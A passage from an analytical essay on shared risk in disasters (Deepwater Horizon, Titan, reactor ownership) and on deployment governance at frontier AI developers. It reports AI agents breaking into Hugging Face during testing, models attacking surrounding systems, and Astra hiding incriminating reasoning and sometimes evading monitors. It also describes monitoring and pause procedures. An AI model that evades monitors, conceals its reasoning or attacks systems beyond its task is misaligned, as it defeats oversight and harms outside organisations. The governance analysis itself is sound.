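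Several of the people in charge were also new to their posts, and being aboard put them in danger without making them familiar with the well. BP's regular representative had left for training four days before the explosion, and a replacement had taken over. David Sims, BP's drilling and completions operations manager, had been in his job for 18 days and toured the rig hours before the explosion. The Los Angeles Times reported that an investigator counted five people in the chain of command with less than six months' experience. Sims denied that the changes had played any part.

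Having senior visitors on the rig may have confused the emergency response. Daun Winslow, a Transocean division manager, was there on a tour and had no place in the rig's chain of command, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010). When he reached the bridge, the captain asked him whether to disconnect the rig from the well. The Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) quotes Winslow's answer: "If you haven't disconnected by now, please do". The attempt failed, and an earlier one might have failed too, but the captain might not have stopped to ask if no senior manager had been there.

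The rig had only a partial risk split, because the people who planned the test were ashore and the people who ran it were aboard. Both groups contributed to the accident. Those who believe that sharing a danger makes decisions safer can point to the planners' email, but the crew misread the test result even though they were in danger themselves.

### Titan

Titan had no such division between shore and ship. Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, had designed the submersible and was piloting it towards the wreck of the Titanic in June 2023 when it imploded, killing him and four others. He made the decisions, stood to benefit from them and was exposed to the danger, and he had as much technical evidence about it as anyone.

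The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced a report of more than 300 pages with 17 safety recommendations. The board's chairman said the loss was preventable, and the report found that Rush had ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations (Michigan Public, 2025). He had received those warnings repeatedly, according to *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025).

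The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports that OceanGate, under financial pressure in 2023, stored Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter, and that changes in temperature damaged the hull. It also reports that no independent body had reviewed the vessel, although independent review is the usual practice for submersibles.

Rush might have known that the danger was serious and decided that the fame and his company's future were worth it. More probably he thought the danger was small, because few people would knowingly accept a substantial chance of death for the proceeds of one dive. In that case he would have had the right gains and losses in the break-even formula but the wrong probability. Piloting the submersible himself did not correct that probability, but an outside inspection could have.

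Taleb and Sandis could answer that people who misjudge risk are eventually eliminated by it, as Rush was when he died aboard Titan. But four other people died with him, and they had no part in designing or approving the vessel. For them Titan did have a risk split, because they were exposed to the consequences of Rush's decision, even though he was aboard too.

His death also ended his legal exposure. The board said it would have passed the case to the Department of Justice if he had survived, and he might have faced criminal charges. A pilot who expects to die in any serious accident has little reason to fear a trial afterwards, so physical danger can replace legal exposure instead of adding to it. This matters here if he would have feared prison more than a danger he didn't believe in.

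### Comparing the cases

Chernobyl needs two rows in the comparison, because the designers and the operators made separate decisions.

| Decision | Who decided | Who stood to gain | Exposed | What the decision-makers knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chernobyl: leave the rods unchanged | The designers | The designers and the power system | Plant staff and the region | The flaw |
| Chernobyl: continue the test | The plant's staff | The plant | The same staff and the region | The rule about 15 rods, but not why it mattered |
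| Davis-Besse: delay the inspection | The NRC, at FirstEnergy's request | FirstEnergy | Workers and neighbours | Probable cracks, but apparently not the cavity |
| Fukushima: review the estimate first | TEPCO executives | TEPCO | Workers and residents | The 15.7-metre estimate |
| Deepwater Horizon: carry on after the test | BP and Transocean staff aboard, following plans from shore | BP and Transocean | Everyone aboard, and the coast | The test result, which they misread |
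| Titan: keep diving | Rush | Rush and OceanGate | Rush and four others | Repeated warnings |

The decision-makers were clearly in danger in the Chernobyl control room and on Titan, and mostly so on the Deepwater Horizon. These cases show that sharing the danger is not enough to prevent an accident, though it may still help.

In every case there was some kind of warning, and someone with the power to act on it discounted it. This is the most obvious thing the cases have in common, and it favours the view that knowledge and authority matter most. But investigators look for warnings after a disaster, and alarming estimates that turn out to be wrong don't get long published reports. A similar search would probably find warnings at plants that never had an accident.

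Counting accidents also can't show whether a risk split makes them more likely. Suppose 900 of 1,000 hazardous sites have a risk split and every site has a 1% chance of an accident. On average ten sites will have one, nine of them with a split, although the split made no difference. If the sites without a split were twice as safe, about 95% of the accidents would happen at sites with one, instead of 90%. Five accidents are too few to detect that difference, particularly when Chernobyl can be classed as having a split or not, depending on which decision the analyst picks.

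The evidence so far leaves out places where nothing went badly wrong. Other Soviet plants with the same rods and designers as Chernobyl didn't blow up. Owners of plants like Davis-Besse also lost money whenever they shut their plants down, yet they found cracks before the surrounding metal had corroded so badly. A risk split doesn't make a disaster inevitable, but these examples don't show how much it raises the chance of one.

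### Reactors that changed owners

A better test would follow many reactors, most of them uneventful, while their owners' incentives changed. Those incentives changed in the United States when states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Hausman (2011), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, an early version of her study, reports that some policymakers feared profit-seeking companies would neglect safety, while others expected them to work hard to avoid expensive shutdowns.

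Hausman compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose incidents fell from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the rest. By this method, the sale accounts for a drop of two incidents a year, not four, because the other two would probably have disappeared anyway.

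The published version of *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that after utilities sold the plants and price regulation ended, safety improved on various measures and the reactors produced more electricity. Critics had expected the buyers to cut corners, but they seem to have run the plants at least as carefully as the utilities had.

The improvement probably came from the owners' greater financial exposure to breakdowns after the sales. A utility with regulated prices can usually recover much of its costs from customers, but an independent producer earns nothing from a reactor that isn't running. Fewer breakdowns are good for both profits and safety. Physical danger to executives can't explain the improvement, because the sales did not move any of them closer to a reactor.

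Other things changed along with the incentives. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, point out that for decades most companies had owned only one or two reactors. The sales moved many reactors into larger fleets, whose managers could compare plants and move experienced staff between them. If that caused the improvement, it is stronger evidence that knowledge matters than that exposure does. Buyers may also have chosen reactors that were already about to improve, and the method would wrongly count that improvement as an effect of the sale.

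Hausman's data are also limited to events frequent enough to measure. The United States has had no meltdown since 1979, so no study of its reactors can show directly whether the sales raised or lowered the risk of one.

The owner's financial incentive may even make some dangers worse. A company that loses money whenever its reactor stops has good reason to prevent breakdowns, but equally good reason to postpone inspections that require a shutdown. FirstEnergy wanted to keep Davis-Besse running in the winter of 2001, and the hole in the reactor's lid had not yet interrupted production. In a short article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) also notes that some ageing plants may be struggling to stay profitable, and an owner who expects to close a plant soon has less to gain from maintaining it.

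### Utilities that police one another

After Three Mile Island, American utilities had reason to worry about each other's reactors as well as their own, because another accident anywhere could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that this shared danger transformed the industry's safety. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Rees describes appalling practices before the accident and credits much of the improvement to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities set up to inspect one another.

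The Price-Anderson Act also ties reactor owners together financially, by making them contribute to a common fund if an accident at any plant causes very large damages. Devanney, a blogger and fierce critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact". He writes that INPO sent teams of experienced plant operators to every American plant, and that an owner who refused its inspections would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance.

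This arrangement combines three things that were separate in the accidents. The utilities had something to lose from another utility's carelessness, their inspectors knew what a badly run plant looked like, and the threat to a plant's insurance gave them some power over its owner. The Soviet plants had no comparable exchange of information. In 1975 a reactor at Leningrad of the same type as Chernobyl's had an accident that pointed to weaknesses in the design, but the IAEA group found that Chernobyl's staff never learned what had happened or why.

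But utilities that police each other share an interest in keeping bad news quiet as well as in preventing accidents. Their policing protects the people near a plant only as long as keeping those people safe also protects the industry's reputation. And if INPO inspected every plant, as Devanney says, then its inspectors visited Davis-Besse, and the corrosion there still went through 6 inches of steel.

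The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead traces American nuclear safety culture to the protesters who opposed plants such as Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire. To be taken seriously, they had to learn each plant's faults as well as the regulations. The 1979 accident then brought more rules and stricter enforcement, until a Republican Congress turned against them in the 1990s.

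On this account, exposed people informed themselves and used the law to get a say. The argument comes from a magazine, while Rees's book is built on fieldwork, so Rees has better evidence about what happened inside the plants. He may still give the utilities too much credit, because fear of protesters and regulators was one reason an accident elsewhere could hurt them. The inspections, common liability and tougher regulation also covered the whole country at once, so there is no group of American plants without them to use as a comparison.

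## Who decides on deployment at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers mostly assess their own models, and the chief executive usually makes the final decision on deployment. By contrast, American utilities inspected one another's reactors after Three Mile Island.

A developer can deploy a model externally, to customers or the public, or internally, for its own staff to use. A model can harm outsiders before any customer uses it, so the rules for unreleased models matter as much as the rules for releases. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

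### OpenAI's approval procedure

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test what a new model can do in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel from different parts of the company, which judges whether the model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical model could open an unprecedented one.

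If the model reaches either level, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group decides whether they are good enough. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or propose stronger protections, though OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The group only advises. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He or his designate also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. OpenAI says leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

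OpenAI set up its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to oversee major releases (OpenAI, 2025). The committee can ask for reports and has the formal power to reverse a decision. But a release doesn't need its approval, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in. It gets much of its information from the managers it oversees.

The framework covers a model that stays inside the company if it works as an agent that carries out tasks on its own and is a substantial advance on earlier systems. Models rated High need adequate safeguards before deployment, and those rated Critical also need them during development. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. For internal use, it applies only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's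 Irish subsidiary oversees the risk.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the newest account, describes safety reviews between research and internal deployment, and again before external deployment. The advisory group may take part in these reviews, and the board committee oversees the process.

### Anthropic's approval procedure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, last revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in July 2026. Under the policy, its specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly deployed model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Other staff criticise the draft. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy.

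The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see the report after those two have approved it. The trust's members own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Both bodies must approve the report beforehand if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. A veto makes sense here because the argument could excuse almost anything if a competitor was equally careless. But the executives who want to go ahead are presumably also the first to judge how much their case depends on it.

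Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after recognising them. Outsiders may therefore learn about these risks only after staff have started using the model.

Evidence circulates fairly widely inside the company. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and other staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version, though before July 2026 they were all entitled to the full one. Staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and a board member can receive the complaint if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. Arnold Aldrich, who could have stopped the Challenger launch, received far less information about the seals than these employees receive about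 risks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests the model | Company staff, sometimes with outside testers | Company staff, with outside testers as appropriate |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, usually with some outside experts |
| Approves | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can stop a decision | Board committee, by reversing it | Board and trust, if marginal risk carries the case |
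| Rules for internal use | Cover agents that are a substantial advance | Cover models with significantly greater risks |
| Other employees | Can request a summary and raise concerns | Can read most or all of the report and raise concerns |

Other developers have also kept approval inside the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* required a corporate governance body to accept a written safety case before the release of any model that had reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. It required the same for large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Under Meta's framework from the same year, a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more tests or require more protection. Elon Musk's company xAI assigned responsibility for particular dangers to named "risk owners".

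Under the published rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, neither ordinary employees nor the people a catastrophe would kill can stop a release. Anthropic's trustees come closest to an outside check. Governments may have more influence in practice than the frameworks suggest. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reports in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* that OpenAI obtained official approval before releasing GPT-5.6, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive.

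Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a break-even probability, the risk above which it would refuse to deploy. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic asks whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. This resembles the first condition Hansson tested, which he rejected because it allows a company to endanger one person for another's benefit.

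### The board that removed Altman

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 suggest that a board's veto can be weaker in practice than in law. The company's non-profit board had full legal authority over it, and the independent directors held no shares. On 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

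It is not clear that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and that board members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

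These accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it can't judge whether a model is safe, even if no particular model is in dispute. On Toner's account, the directors had the same problem as Dick Scobee, Challenger's commander, who could have said "no go" but lacked the information he needed to use that power. Unlike Scobee, the directors did use their power, but their decision was reversed.

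The staff's motives are hard to separate. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had given them almost no explanation for firing him. His departure also put at risk a planned sale of employee shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and from which they stood to gain. Investors and staff could reverse the board's decision because the company was worth little without its people. Nobody asked them to force the release of a model the board had called dangerous, so the episode doesn't show that they would have done so.

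OpenAI published its first safety framework the following month. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article about the framework, describes a hierarchy in which the board was at the top and the chief executive could overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The current version of the framework keeps both features.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original commitment, made in 2023, went further than its rivals' frameworks require today. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, a commitment restated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

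On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a narrower commitment to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

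Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, which may be when a pause is most needed. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not committed to pausing in them.

The company's reason is that one developer's pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Whether this is right depends on how rivals respond. In a hypothetical industry of four developers, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3.9%. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, it falls to about 3.0%. The pause increases the overall risk only if it raises the risk from each of the other three above about 1.33%, perhaps because the careful developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models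 or influence regulation.

This effect is possible, but Anthropic argues for it in general terms and acknowledges that the situation had not yet arisen. The company would also gain commercially from not having to stop, so outsiders have some reason to want stronger evidence.

Evidence about the capabilities of Anthropic's models was also becoming harder to interpret. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing their own goals. The timing may be a coincidence, since a policy rewrite of this size probably took months.

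Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The people bound by the promise could therefore also propose weakening it. A defender of the change can reasonably say that leaving in place a promise the company no longer intended to keep would have misled the public, and that the new policy at least requires Anthropic to publish its reasoning about risk.

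### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026, although its framework didn't set a length for any pause. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its most advanced models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It let each kind of work resume once staff judged it safe.

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

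The advisers had a much lighter burden of proof than Thiokol's engineers. NASA's managers wanted proof that cold seals would fail, whereas OpenAI acted because nobody could show that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has done this before out of caution.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This form of training rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

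Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff couldn't proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

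OpenAI's own testers held most of the evidence, and the framework gave the decision to Altman or someone he designated. The break-in and the test results seem to have persuaded them to pause. Either concern for the public or self-interest could explain the pause, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and another attack by its agents could have brought lawsuits and damaged its reputation. We can't tell from its announcements how much each motive mattered.

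OpenAI's restraint had limits, and it restarted the large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company declared Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, which gives some idea of what OpenAI stood to gain.

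OpenAI reported several tests in which Astra behaved more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. Another set of tests used the hardest tasks from the exercise behind the Hugging Face break-in to check whether a model would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing its work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

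OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, to explain that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

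OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. This reduced the danger, but the company acknowledged that it would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Too much caution could harm organisations under attack, much as delaying a medicine can harm patients.

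The framework was out of date by then. OpenAI had said in it that it expected to revise the document before any model became Critical. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after first saying that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The testers' evidence outweighed the release plan, but OpenAI already had the earlier Astra to sell, so it lost less by holding back the successor than it would have with nothing new to offer.

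### What staff can do without a veto

Some OpenAI staff can now stop a model while it is running. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The default is therefore to stop work, whereas in the Columbia case managers stopped the engineers' request for photographs of the damaged wing. OpenAI also announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* page in November 2026. The power to stop a model during an incident doesn't extend to deciding whether to release it.

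Employees who disagree with a release can argue against it, report a breach, go public or leave. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026. Such letters carry no formal power, although OpenAI's staff got a board decision reversed within days in 2023 with a letter threatening mass resignation. Executives have much less reason to change course when the employees warning them intend to stay.

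When employees resign over safety, the company loses people who understand the risks. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI the same spring, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back the shares. Anthropic now promises that its agreements won't prevent current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

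Yeniçağ reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led safety at OpenAI, resigned in the summer of 2026 after five years there. Its report gives no indication that he objected to a particular model. Saachi Jain took over temporarily, and the safety department moved under Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development and launch decisions.

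He may be right, since objections are easier to deal with before a launch date is set. After Challenger, though, NASA had its safety organisation report to the head of the agency, outside the shuttle programme. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, had reversed his recommendation against launching after his superior told him to put on his "management hat". An executive responsible for both research and safety has to act in both roles every day.

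### How free the executives are

Amodei told the CBS programme 60 Minutes in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and he agreed that nobody had elected him or Altman. He wants governments to regulate the technology.

A contrary view is that the executives don't really decide either. If one of them stopped, investors would appoint somebody else, or a rival would build the same model a few months later. On this view, it matters little who runs the company or what they stand to lose. Anthropic's reason for changing its promise is a milder version of the same argument.

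The events of November 2023 give this view some support, because investors and staff overcame a board with full legal authority. But they did so to keep a chief executive, and the episode probably made Altman harder to replace. The events of August 2026 are more direct evidence against the view. OpenAI slowed down with a share sale ahead, while its main competitor was insisting that it didn't need to, and OpenAI's investors didn't remove Altman.

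The pause was short and partial, however, and OpenAI released Astra soon afterwards. The pause shows that an executive can delay for weeks at considerable expense, but nobody has tested whether he could stop for a year while rivals moved ahead. Executives also partly created the constraint themselves, because they chose how much money to raise and from whom. Even a chief executive who expected to be replaced could still tell the public what his testers had found, which would make it harder for his successor to go ahead quietly.

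### Engineers and managers

At Thiokol, the engineers knew about the seals, but managers decided whether to recommend launch. Technical knowledge and authority are less sharply divided at AI developers. Amodei was a researcher before he ran a company, and OpenAI's research leaders explain its pauses to the press. Aldrich and Jesse Moore truthfully said that nobody had told them about the engineers' concerns, but executives who receive written reports on every major model would find it hard to claim the same.

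AI engineers also have more to gain from a release. Boisjoly had no obvious personal stake in launching Challenger on a particular morning, but many AI researchers own shares whose value depends on successful models. Some of the people best placed to object to a release therefore stand to profit from it. They can still object, as Kokotajlo's case shows, but doing so can put a lot of their money at risk.

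The bigger difference from Challenger is that AI engineers often don't know whether a model is safe either. Boisjoly had photographs of soot and a mechanical explanation of why cold rubber would seal late. OpenAI's testers can report that Astra passed their tests and that it can sometimes hide its reasoning, but nobody can yet inspect a model and show that it will behave well outside those tests. This is closer to Columbia, where engineers suspected damage they could not see. Giving engineers more authority helps less when they are uncertain, although they could at least insist on more tests.

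On paper, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power to stop a deployment than Thiokol had to stop the Challenger launch in 1986. Altman can approve a deployment against the group's advice. George Hardy of NASA said that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the contractor could have kept Challenger on the ground by repeating its initial recommendation not to launch.

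## Whether AI executives face the same danger as everyone else

The managers who approved the Challenger launch stayed on the ground, but if an AI model wiped out humanity, the people who had approved it would die too. Sam Altman made this point at a Wall Street Journal event in 2023, when an interviewer asked whether he had a bunker. He said he had "structures" but no bunker, and added, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong", according to Business Insider. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

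If he is right, AI executives would face the same danger as everyone else in the worst case, just as the Manhattan Project's physicists could not have escaped a burning atmosphere. A supporter of shared danger could argue that AI already has the safeguard Taleb and Sandis want, and more fully than a helicopter whose mechanic flies in it only occasionally.

This argument is sound for human extinction, but it doesn't cover disasters that some people would survive. It also shows only that executives have as much to lose as other people, which doesn't mean they would accept the same risk.

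### Disasters with survivors

Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI could go "very badly" in two ways, according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*. People could lose control of the future to AI, or a small group could use AI to hold power over everyone else. The heads of AI developers might belong to that group. Altman argued that nobody should have such power, but his company would be well placed to take it. Executives and the public could therefore have directly opposed interests when it comes to the second danger.

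Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Dario Amodei warned the same session that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. An engineered pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave most of humanity alive. A rich person could leave the city early, live in isolation for months and pay for private medical care.

Even imperfect protection could change a selfish person's decision considerably. Take the manager from the invented launch, who gains 10 by going ahead and would lose 10,000 by dying. If a pandemic would kill 10% of people and he was as likely to die as anyone else, his expected loss from it would be 1,000, and he would accept a risk of about 1% that it happens. If living in a remote house cut his own chance of dying to 2%, his expected loss would fall to 200 and he would accept a risk of 4.8%, the same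 as when he stayed on the ground during the launch.

This leaves out his family, his friends and the economy that gives his money value. An executive who lives near a laboratory in San Francisco might also be in greater danger than a farmer, at least until the executive left the area.

Money would probably help less in a large cyberattack. An executive can buy a generator for his house, but his company needs electricity and working data centres. If an attack cut these off, he could lose more money than most people, but people who depend on hospital equipment could die.

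### Guns, gas masks and a bunker

There is little good evidence about how AI executives have prepared for a disaster, and most of it concerns Altman. SFist (2016) quotes a New Yorker profile in which he said he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks. He also said he had land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. His backup plan if a pandemic came was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

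The other well-known story is about Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In 2023 he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), which takes the quotation from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. He thought governments would want the technology badly enough to put its makers in danger. Entering the bunker would be optional. Hetzner and Ivanova don't report that anyone built it.

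These stories are weak evidence about decisions to deploy AI. Altman's list is ten years old, and his New Zealand plan was for a pandemic. Sutskever wanted protection from other people, and he later voted to dismiss Altman, so he cared how the company behaved. Many ordinary Americans prepared fallout shelters in the 1950s and 1960s, which doesn't suggest that they minded nuclear war any less.

Business Insider reports that Douglas Rushkoff, who wrote a book about the preparations of the very rich, thinks their shelters are unlikely to work because closed ecosystems are fragile and contamination could get in. But a person who wrongly believes his shelter will save him has the same incentive to take risks as one who is right. To show that private shelters made executives careless, a researcher would need to know what the executives believed about their shelters and whether those with shelters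 took more risks.

Executives also face a physical danger that most people don't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports two attacks on Altman's San Francisco home in one week in early April 2026. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes a firebombing and a shooting near his property, though OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated. That week, Altman wrote, "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

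Attacks of this kind are crimes, and the exposure they create is also a poor safeguard. It depends on who is famous and whom an attacker blames. It would give an executive a reason to hire guards or say less in public, but no better information about his models. A few days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre but had no say over any model.

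### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, but its staff had to deal with the attack. Shelters were irrelevant to this attack. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026).

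Delangue said that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted. Developers restrict their models partly to stop criminals from using them, but here the restrictions also hindered a victim. Hugging Face had to deal with the precautions of several developers as well as the failure of another.

OpenAI's staff were in no physical danger from the break-in. The company risked lawsuits, tighter regulation and damage to its reputation, and the pause that followed delayed its research. That exposure was substantial, but it depended on someone detecting the attack and tracing it to OpenAI. An executive's fear of extinction gives him no particular reason to prevent an incident like this one, unless he sees it as a sign that something much worse could happen.

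| If this happened | Who would be harmed | What executives would stand to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Everyone | Their lives, like everyone else |
| An engineered pandemic | People in every country | Possibly their lives, though money might protect them |
| A large cyberattack | People who rely on the systems it hits | Mostly money, reputation and legal safety |
| A few people taking power through AI | Everyone outside the group | Perhaps nothing, if they belonged to it |
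| A break-in during testing | The organisation attacked and its users | Reputation, legal safety and time |

The roles are most clearly separate in the last row. Of the five events, only a break-in has already happened. The weight given to the first row should depend on how likely extinction is, and people disagree about that.

### Shares, wealth and glory

If extinction were the main danger, executives and the public would have the same thing to lose. But the break-even probability also depends on what each person stands to gain. If AI cures diseases, executives will benefit along with everyone else, and they will also own shares in the companies that made the cures possible.

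Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* that in February 2026 Anthropic put its value at $380 billion and OpenAI was worth an estimated $500 billion. OpenAI's value had risen almost sixfold since the employee share sale it planned in late 2023.

These figures don't show what any individual owns, but a person with one ten-thousandth of Anthropic would have held shares worth $38 million. If the owners had divided both companies equally among the world's eight billion people, each would have received about $110. Most people would benefit from AI by using it rather than owning it, and some lose money when it succeeds. Axios reports that software companies' shares lost $2 trillion in value in early 2026 as investors realised which human tasks the latest models could do.

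The economist Charles Jones gives a reason to doubt that executives should be willing to take larger risks than the public. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth, and he notes that rich people would be "much less willing to take such gambles". A second million does less for a person than the first, but a rich person loses at least as much by dying as a poor one.

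One version of his model gives a sense of the size of this effect. If *c* is what a person consumes in a year, measured in multiples of the American average, the value of that year to him is

7 − 1/*c*

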